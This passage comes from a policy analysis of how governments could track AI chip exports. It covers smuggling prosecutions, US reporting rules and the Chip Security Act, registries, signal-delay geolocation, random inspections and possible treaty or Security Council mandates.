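Other cases follow a similar pattern. An indictment from November 2025 describes shipments through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, to China (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four American federal cases since 2025 that used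 the same methods, namely shell companies and false paperwork.

It is mostly unclear how investigators first learned of these schemes. The bank records and emails in the Lui case are evidence of the alleged crime, but prosecutors have not said what led them to investigate. News reports on the Super Micro, Thai-Malaysian and Taiwanese cases don't explain it either. Nvidia told reporters that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but did not say which ones. None of the cases is known to have started with a mismatch between an exporter's report and an importer's.

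In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

### Estimates of the total

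Journalists and researchers have found signs of a much larger trade than the court cases cover. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Its sources were sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A US House committee concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips.

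The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate in 2025. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers inferred the total from incomplete evidence, including press reports of individual deals, because customs statistics don't identify smuggled chips.

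The upper end of this range is more than ten times the lower end, so the median deserves little weight on its own. The later prosecutions make the lowest figures less likely. If the charges are true, Lui and the Super Micro group together diverted close to 80,000 chips, and if even a modest share of those were diverted in 2024, the total for that year would have been above 10,000. The prosecutions are much weaker evidence about the upper end, because nobody knows what proportion of smugglers get caught.

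### Reports that exporters already file

The closest American equivalent to a supplier's notification under resolution 1051 is the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* lets an exporter use NAC to send certain advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries without a licence if it notifies the Commerce Department first.

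Suppose a company wants to sell powerful graphics cards for video games to a distributor in Shanghai. It needs a written purchase order. At least 25 calendar days before shipping, it submits a form with details of the sale, the card's TPP and performance density, and a data sheet showing whether the card is meant for data centres. Within those 25 days, the department can tell the company it needs a licence. If it doesn't, on the last day an online system issues either a confirmation number, which the company enters in its export declaration, or an instruction to apply for a licence.

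The department can therefore turn a notice into a licence application, a power that the joint unit in New York never had over ordinary dual-use goods. In other respects NAC is weaker. The distributor in Shanghai files nothing, so the department has no second report to compare with the first. One notice can cover several shipments to the same user, with quantities based on estimates of future sales. The exception also excludes data-centre chips above the upper performance threshold, such as the H100, so the government receives no NAC notices about the chips that smugglers most want.

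Licence exception NAC appears to have survived the changes of November 2026. The contents list of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 740* still included it that August, and Holland & Knight mention only two licence exceptions that the new rule removed, neither of them NAC.

The new rule abolished the validated end-user programme for data centres, which the Commerce Department had created in 2024. The department could approve a foreign data centre in advance, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence for each sale. In return, the operator had to submit regular reports and admit American inspectors. The programme came closer than any other American rule to the bargain the UN offered Iraq, in which the buyer could import freely as long as inspectors could see the goods.

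A narrower exemption has replaced it in the five countries with new licence requirements. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if the transfers are reported. Morrison Foerster write that the exporter or other party making the transfer has to report, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a monthly report by the recipient. An exporter can report what it shipped and a recipient can report what arrived, and the Iraqi mechanism required both.

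Malaysia has begun collecting its own information on AI chips. In July 2025 it started requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to the authorities for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. Malaysian import figures could serve as the second report that the American rules lack, but only if the two governments shared their data.

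| Rule | Who reports, and when | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing | The exporter, at least 25 days before shipment | Certain chips for China and other arms-embargoed countries, but not the most powerful data-centre chips | Apparently in force |
| Validated end-user programme | The data-centre operator, at regular intervals | Foreign data centres approved in advance | Abolished in November 2026 |
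| Exemption for US-headquartered buyers | The exporter or the recipient (law firms differ), monthly | Chips sent to five countries with a high risk of diversion | In force since November 2026 |
| Licence terms for the H200 | The exporter, with its licence application | Chips for China and Macau with a TPP below 21,000 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped H200 sales |
| Malaysian disclosure rule | The data-centre operator | Imports of AI processors, and power use | Announced |

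### The Chip Security Act

None of these rules requires anyone to check where a chip is after delivery. In May 2025, a group of American lawmakers proposed such a requirement in the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to reliably verify whether a chip had been illegally diverted. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion. The mechanism can be hardware or software that reveals a chip's location, or a periodic inventory at the customer's site. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which goes much further than the text. The bill does not make location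 tracking or remote shutdown compulsory, and it lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Rehman (2026) criticized the option of periodic inventories in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise. Rehman objected that the bill does not require random or short-notice visits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, and UNSCOM had insisted on unannounced inspections for the same reason. In the Super Micro case, fake equipment brought in for an inspection allegedly fooled the inspector.

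The chip industry objected mainly on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

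Opponents also feared that the bill would reduce American companies' export sales. Three security companies argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase sales, because the government could approve exports faster (NBC, relayed by Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). The three companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit from the law. Neither prediction has been tested, because no country yet requires such checks.

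Nvidia also argues that smuggling is "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", but the sums in the indictments suggest that buyers disagreed. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, said that some in the industry claimed to know of no smuggling while the diversion problem remained unsolved.

The technical objection became much weaker on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. Some of its foreign customers will have to install a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show American government auditors where the chips are, according to Eastland. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but not to a trading company that buys servers and says it will resell them in Singapore.

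A few days later the Chip Security Act cleared its last major obstacle in committee. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so both measures were likely to become law, but neither had done so by early December.

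## What a notification system could and could not show about AI chips

Most parts of the Iraqi procedure, in which the seller's side and the buyer's side each file a report and inspectors look at the goods, have a workable equivalent for AI chips. A few would work better than they did in Iraq, because data-centre chips have serial numbers and newer ones can be authenticated over a network. But reports would not reveal chips that nobody had registered, and even a complete register would show only where the chips were and who owned them.

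Researchers have published designs for such a system since at least 2023. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of who owns each data-centre chip. Governments would start the entries at the factory and inspect chips at random to check the directory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) thought it highly feasible to set up such a register within a year.

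The closest parallel to resolution 1051 is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries that joined would give a monitoring body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, much as UNSCOM required notice before Iraq moved a tagged machine. For a transfer between countries, both the sender and the receiver would arrange the route, custody and receipt with that body.

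Several of these designs borrow from nuclear inspection, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's tools one by one. The Iraqi mechanism is a less familiar precedent, but it is closer to the AI chip case in one respect, because it followed commercial goods through ordinary trade.

### Which goods to list

An exporter must be able to apply the list without knowing what the buyer intends. AI chips are fairly easy to list in this way because only a few companies design them and an official can work out a chip's total processing performance from its data sheet. The rest of the equipment in a data centre is harder to list.

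High-bandwidth memory is the input most closely tied to the number of AI chips produced. It consists of stacked memory chips that a packaging plant mounts beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Monitors could therefore use reports of memory deliveries as a second count of chip production. An H100 has five working stacks, so a plant that received five million stacks and reported making 900,000 H100s would have to account for the remaining 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. Some of those stacks might be defective or still in storage, and an inspector could ask to see them.

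Cooling equipment is much less informative. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

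Electricity also has many uses besides AI. A steady load of 10 megawatts might be a data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose to account for chips instead of power.

| Goods | Other common users | What a report could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Scientific computing, such as climate models | The number, model and owner of the chips |
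| High-bandwidth memory | Few outside AI and scientific computing | An upper limit on how many chips a packaging plant could have made |
| Servers | Almost every business, unless they contain AI chips | Where groups of AI chips went together |
| Fast network switches | Ordinary cloud companies and supercomputer centres | A hint that somebody is linking many chips |
| Electrical transformers | Factories, hospitals, housing | The power capacity of a site that monitors already know |
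| Cooling equipment | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | The same, plus a visible sign at the largest sites |

The Iraqi rules required Iraq to report more kinds of goods than its suppliers' governments had to report. The same division could work for the goods in the lower half of the table. A data-centre operator could declare its switches, transformers and cooling equipment when it registered a site, so that not every maker of electrical equipment would have to report its sales. Only chips, memory and servers containing AI chips would then need reports from both the supplying and receiving sides.

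### Two reports and a serial number

The joint unit in New York gave each sale a number so that it could match Iraq's form with the supplier's. A chip's serial number can also be used to match records, and it stays with the chip through later sales. A monitor could compare the serial numbers of the chips a seller shipped with those a buyer registered. If two owners registered the same number, at least one of them would have made a false entry or have a chip with a copied number.

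The order for 27 servers in the Lui case shows how this might work. If each server held eight chips, the exporter would have reported the serial numbers of 216 chips bound for Kuala Lumpur. Had the servers gone straight on to China, no Malaysian data centre would have registered the chips, and the missing registrations would have led officials to the buyer without an email from one of Lui's partners. But a front company could have registered all 216 chips from an empty office. The exporter's report and the registration would then have matched, even though both relied on what the buyer said, as could also happen in Iraq.

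A notification system would be weakest at resale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers all report transfers to a registry, and argues that these sophisticated companies are fully capable of doing so. That is true of Nvidia and the few large distributors. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the distributors mostly sell through resellers, which are numerous small firms all over the world. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip through all its paperwork, and would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

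Shavit's proposal has a better rule for intermediaries than resolution 1051 did. If unfinished chips disappear between the factory and the final owner, whoever held them last is responsible. Under the Iraqi mechanism, a broker benefited from not asking where the goods were going. A registry could extend Shavit's rule to finished chips, so that a reseller stayed responsible for a chip until the next owner registered it. Small firms would then have a reason to insist that their customers register, but the rule would not deter a front company that planned to close after one deal.

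### Tags, inspections and random checks

UNSCOM attached its own tags to Iraqi equipment, whereas a chip already has an identity when it leaves the factory. An inspector who only reads the label can still be fooled. The fake servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment runs. For stronger proof, an inspector can use attestation, in which a working chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it.

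Inspectors could also identify a chip by its physical peculiarities. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a three-second test whose results differ slightly from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, each chip's results were generally similar to one another and distinct from those of other chips, but they occasionally varied a lot. Twenty-four chips are far too few to show that the method could tell millions apart. The test might still serve as a backup when an inspector suspects that somebody has copied a key.

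Inspectors also need to know what should be at a site. American export records show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it has now. UNSCOM solved this problem with its site protocols and Iraq's half-yearly declarations.

A government that can't send inspectors everywhere could ask owners to send in their chips instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the burden should be small. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country, but a chip held in Hong Kong could be flown to Singapore in about four hours. The proposal requires a recognised courier, partly to make this harder.

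How many chips would officials have to check? Take a register of 100,000 chips, of which 1 per cent, or 1,000, are not where the register says they are. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is in its place. If officials check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many chips are missing.

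| Chips missing, out of 100,000 on the register | Chance that 300 random checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 per cent | About 300 |
| 100 | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3 per cent | About 26,000 |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the register. If 1 per cent of 20 million registered chips were missing, 300 checks would still be enough, but that 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips. Officials would need about 60,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 of the 20 million had disappeared.

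Now suppose that a smuggler has another 1,000 chips that never entered the register. Officials draw their sample from the register, so 300 checks would find none of these chips, and neither would checking all 100,000 entries. To catch them, inspectors have to start with the chips in a rack and look up each serial number in the register. This finds unregistered chips at any site they visit, but not at sites they don't know about.

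A gap can also have an innocent cause. At one American supercomputing centre, according to Avellar and Grunewald, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. If owners failed to report a year of such replacements, 300 checks would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one harmless gap. Inspectors would soon learn to ignore missing chips if the registry was not updated when chips broke.

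### Locating a chip by signal delay

An electronic method could check far more chips than inspectors can. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × speed of light

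Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in China, but it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Light moves at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, so the limit is usually nearer 400 kilometres. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the limit for each one.

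The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds could still be in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that checks in such places need to be unusually accurate, and says that network-based checks are not enough on their own.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared the delays measured for a rented cloud machine with its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The delays ruled out nine of the false locations, leaving two along with the true one. One of the 169 measuring points that responded returned a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Delays are precise enough to contradict many false addresses, but far from precise enough to confirm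 which building a chip is in.

A fast reply is evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy or the owner may be delaying the signal. An owner can't make a signal travel faster than light, but there are other ways to cheat. A monitor has to allow for the detours that ordinary internet traffic takes, so a distant chip on a direct private cable might reply quickly enough to pass as a nearer chip on an ordinary connection. Somebody who controlled a landmark could also falsify the times.

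The most serious attack would be to extract the secret key, since any device that held it could reply from near the landmark in the chip's place. Shavit writes that hardware specialists generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat such protections. He adds that most of these attacks visibly damage the chip, which is one reason to keep some physical inspections.

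Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices in the Lui case, even $12.5 million would buy fewer than 400 H100s. They rate the method as highly effective, but they say this is their own judgement, and no government has yet tested the method against smugglers.

The Iraqi mechanism had no equivalent of a chip's signed reply, so UNSCOM had to send someone to confirm where a fermenter was. Because the reply comes from the chip rather than from the seller's or buyer's paperwork, it can expose a false address even when both of them report the same one. The front company with the empty office in Kuala Lumpur could register 216 chips but would struggle to produce quick replies from them.

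*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that it was not possible to know a chip's location or owner after export, but by November 2026 Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to install tracking software.

But a chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection, so a diversion on the way to the data centre would go unnoticed until somebody asked why the chip had never come online. The chip might be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Officials could treat a missing reply as the joint unit treated a missing form, as a reason to ask questions, but only if missing replies were rare. When Iraq stopped sending forms after 1998, a missing form was no longer a useful warning sign.

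### Imports beyond any declared need

UNSCOM could compare Iraq's imports of growth media with what its hospitals used. Computing has no similar measure of legitimate need, because a company can plausibly want as much as it can pay for. Electrical power is the best candidate for setting a limit instead.

Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts. If companies in one country reported importing 100,000 H100s, but the country's data centres had only 40 megawatts available for them, there would be enough power for about 40,000. Officials could then ask where the other 60,000 were. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule covers both figures needed for this comparison.

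A surplus of chips could have a legitimate explanation. Companies often buy chips before their buildings are ready, so officials would have to look for the boxes in a warehouse. A country with plenty of spare power could also pass the test while re-exporting a large part of its imports. Like UNSCOM's test, this one detects only large surpluses.

Customs statistics might supplement notifications. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Ramli, who used existing trade data to look for countries through which companies route semiconductors around export controls. But the customs heading for integrated circuits covers everything from AI chips to washing machine controllers, so an unusual trade flow is at most a hint about where to look.

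A check on individual buyers would compare their orders with their business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing. They concede that a capable evader could set up or buy a company whose business justified the purchase. Iraq did much the same when it bought supplies for its chemical weapons programme in the name of the oil industry.

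### Chips that never entered the register

A new reporting duty would not cover past sales of chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Epoch has located sites that house about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

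UNSCOM faced the same difficulty with Iraq's older equipment and had to build its inventory by visiting sites. The draft treaty would instead have countries themselves find their covered chips, list them and move them to monitored sites within 120 days. Most large companies could probably comply because their chips are recorded in their accounts, but the problem would be owners who chose not to declare their chips.

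Larger undeclared sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. They say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. The Lui and Super Micro charges cover close to 80,000 chips in total, which falls within that range.

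There are two serious replies to this objection. First, old chips wear out and become outdated, so a register of all new chips would cover a growing share of the world's useful computing power. Second, a hidden data centre needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence alongside technical methods. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Gharbiya's gyroscopes came to light in the same way.

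The first reply is weaker than it looks because, although chips fall behind newer ones, developers also learn to do more with the same chips, so an old stock may stay dangerous for longer than its age suggests. Shavit expected older chips to matter less over time, but Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the computing needed for a dangerous system keeps falling. How long the unregistered stock would matter depends on which trend is faster, and nobody can say with much confidence.

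The same trend would make any threshold outdated. The four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that set a ceiling on training differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The monitors in Iraq could also amend their lists, but fermenters changed little between 1988 and 1996. If governments lower a threshold for chips, people will already own unregistered chips that fall between the old limit and the new one. It would be safer to register a wide range of chips from the start and inspect only the most powerful.

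Baker and colleagues don't think any system could forever prevent violations at a fixed level of computing. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, giving time to prepare defences before others could build the same thing. The Iraqi mechanism had no time limit, but a chip registry might be useful for any given purpose for only some years.

A notification system would not cover a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese company, because the chip crosses no border and has no foreign supplier to report it. UNSCOM left whatever Iraq could make for itself to the inspectors inside the country. Doing the same for chips would mean monitoring factories. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in the world in 2023 that could make chips suitable for efficient AI training, and he suggested continuous video of the key machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret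 factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible at present because such plants are so large and complex.

The factories are few and hard to hide, but a government might not let foreign inspectors or cameras into them. This objection is hardest to answer when the United States and China have to check each other's domestic controls, a case Koopmanschap and Barten leave out.

### Rented chips and hidden uses

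If a Chinese company remotely rents H100s in Kuala Lumpur from a Malaysian company, the register stays accurate but does not show the rental, because the chips' location and owner have not changed. This problem hardly arose in Iraq, where a machine's user was nearly always in the same building as the machine.

The best reply is a second set of reports, from the companies that rent out the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each provider calculate how much computing every customer has used, and report the results twice a year to the US government or accredited auditors:

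operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer that rented 1,000 of them for 30 days and achieved 40 per cent of that rate would have performed about 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft treaty would ban a training run.

A customer who wanted to stay below a limit could split the work among ten providers, each of which would see only a tenth of it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers would also have to know who their customers really were, but front companies can rent chips as easily as they can buy them. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power will face both problems.

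Even an honest account of who used how much computing power would not show what they used it for. Shavit writes that there is no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse, since both need the same hardware. With a fermenter, by contrast, an inspector could sample the contents to check what it was being used for.

Shavit's proposal tries to create something like that sample. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy part of the model in its memory and store a hash of it, a short code that is calculated from the data but can't be used to reconstruct it. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. An inspector who later picked that chip would read the code and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced it. They would then repeat short stretches of the training, on computers that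 both sides trusted, to check whether the record was genuine.

Random checks work here for the same reason as before. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and completes a training run of about 10^25 operations in a month. The run occupies almost 4 per cent of the chips, so by Shavit's calculation inspectors need to examine only about 770 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. For the whole world, he assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would take about 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the stock of chips, which is now about twice as large as he assumed.

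The calculation is more solid than the technology. Researchers have found ways to fake training records that pass earlier checks. Shavit also knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training an AI model or calculating a climate forecast, so he would have exempted some chips. Two years later, Baker and colleagues described six separate ways to verify how chips are used, but still expected the technical ones to be open to evasion until researchers made substantial progress. For now, governments could build a system that counts and locates chips, but not one that reliably shows what the chips are doing.

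### Trade secrets

A chip registry would hold sensitive information. A competitor could use the numbers and addresses to work out how fast a company was expanding, and an enemy could use them to pick targets. Baker and colleagues accept both risks but consider ownership much less sensitive than use, because records of use would contain the models and methods. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. According to Scher and colleagues, the two countries did this under a classified agreement attached to the START I treaty of 1991, so governments could share even very sensitive locations with each other and keep them from everyone else.

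The designers hope to avoid disclosing information about use altogether. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is keeping the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Shavit's hashes are a simple example, since an inspector can hold a hash for years without learning anything about the model. The Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements.

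Such methods protect the contents of a computer but do less to protect the register, because somebody has to read it to compare the two reports. Exporters to Iraq had reason to wonder who might see their forms. A Chinese data-centre company would have the same doubts about a register at the US Commerce Department, as would an American company about one in Beijing.

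## Who could require states to report AI chip shipments

Chinese and American companies would not voluntarily send their chip records to each other's governments, so a register covering both would need a rule that both governments had accepted. Iraq's suppliers had to report because the Security Council ordered it. For AI chips, the requirement could come from the Council again, the few states that produce the chips, or a treaty.

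### A Security Council decision

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first find that a situation threatens international peace. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade restrictions or compulsory reports, and every UN member has to comply. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the decision.

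The Council has used Chapter VII to make rules for every state, including its permanent members. In 2001, resolution 1373 required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004, resolution 1540 required them to control exports and transshipment of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But both resolutions left each government to write and enforce its own laws, and neither provided for international inspections. A similar resolution on chips could require every state to collect shipment reports at home. Requiring states to send those reports to a shared office and admit inspectors would go much further than either resolution did.

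The unanimous vote of 1996 is weak evidence that the UN Security Council would take that step. Iraq was not a member of the Council, and the fifteen governments that voted for the mechanism agreed to report their sales to Iraq, but none had to report its own purchases or open a factory to inspectors. Iraq had also lost a war and had accepted the monitoring plans in 1993. Egypt's delegate told the Council that he had considered this acceptance in deciding how to vote. A general rule on AI chips would require the United States to report as the main seller and China as a buyer and manufacturer, and inspectors would have to count chips in both countries. Both governments are permanent members of the Council, and either could veto the rule.

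UNMOVIC wrote that the inspections in Iraq had followed a military conflict, and that its authority to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections". It also concluded that inspections needed unity among the Security Council's permanent members to be effective, because the inspected state would probably exploit any division. Iraq had tried this when the members disagreed about sanctions and disarmament. With AI chips, two of the permanent members would be the main states under inspection, so the members would be divided from the start.

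The wording of the mandate also caused trouble in Iraq. It let inspectors go anywhere but required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq used that requirement to contest visits to sites it considered sensitive. UNMOVIC therefore recommended a specific mandate that the Security Council could adjust later. A resolution on chips would have to settle, for example, whether inspectors allowed to count the processors in a data centre could also ask what they are computing.

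A reporting duty might also be hard to end. Many Council members and inspectors at first expected UNSCOM to finish its work within about a year. If the Council adopted a duty with no time limit, repealing it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A buyer might therefore refuse even a light duty.

### A group of supplier states

The states that supply AI chips and the machines for making them could require reports of shipments without going through the Security Council, where China or Russia could veto the rule. American companies design most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes other essential equipment and materials. If these five governments agreed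 on a reporting rule, it would cover nearly all the advanced chips made outside China.

A supplier group could also include Taiwan, which is not a UN member and has no vote on a Council decision. China would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. (There are ways around this. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.)

Supplier states have coordinated without a treaty before, as the Australia Group did on chemicals. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States in restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, already has a reporting system. Twice a year its members give one another totals of the exports to non-members they have licensed from a list of sensitive goods. But the buyers report nothing,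 Taiwan is not a member, and Russia can block changes because the group decides by consensus. Setting up a new, smaller group would probably be easier than adding an AI chip rule to Wassenaar.

The group could require buyers to report chip shipments as a condition of sale. For example, a Malaysian data-centre company that bought 1,000 chips would have to register them on arrival, and if it did not, its supplier would refuse its next order. Unlike Iraq, Malaysia could reject the arrangement and go without the chips.

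A government might refuse because it had no part in writing the rule, or because it does not want American officials counting its banks' and ministries' computers. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government that wants to be independent in computing may not welcome a register run by its suppliers.

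Buyers may also get their chips elsewhere. President Trump said of China in November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the gap, the supplier states could insist on reports for years. But the few orders suggest that China will accept weaker chips to avoid depending on American ones, and other buyers could do the same if the conditions became too burdensome.

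A supplier group that counted only exports would leave out the chips in American data centres. Buyers would see a double standard, the complaint Russia raised in 1996. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried out that threat, more chips would stay in the United States and be left out of export reports. The threat is hard to reconcile with his government's new export rule, which exempts American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries.

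### A treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but those states have agreed to be inspected. UNMOVIC considered such agreement the better starting point, and cited IAEA and OPCW inspections as examples based on cooperation instead of the threat of force.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that believes AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI training and kept most AI chips at routinely monitored sites. Members could also request a challenge inspection of a place where they suspected undeclared chips or forbidden work.

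The draft's enforcement terms are much harsher than those of resolution 1051. Iraq risked having an undeclared fermenter destroyed, whereas the draft would let members act against any state that appeared to be developing superintelligence, even one that had never joined. They could seize its chips, sabotage its work or, at the extreme, attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

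Governments that reject the limits on training could still adopt the draft's requirement for 14 days' notice of chip transfers. But inspections would be harder to justify without those limits. The United States and China might accept foreign inspectors in their data centres to make sure that neither was building something both feared. They have much less reason to accept them just to verify trade records.

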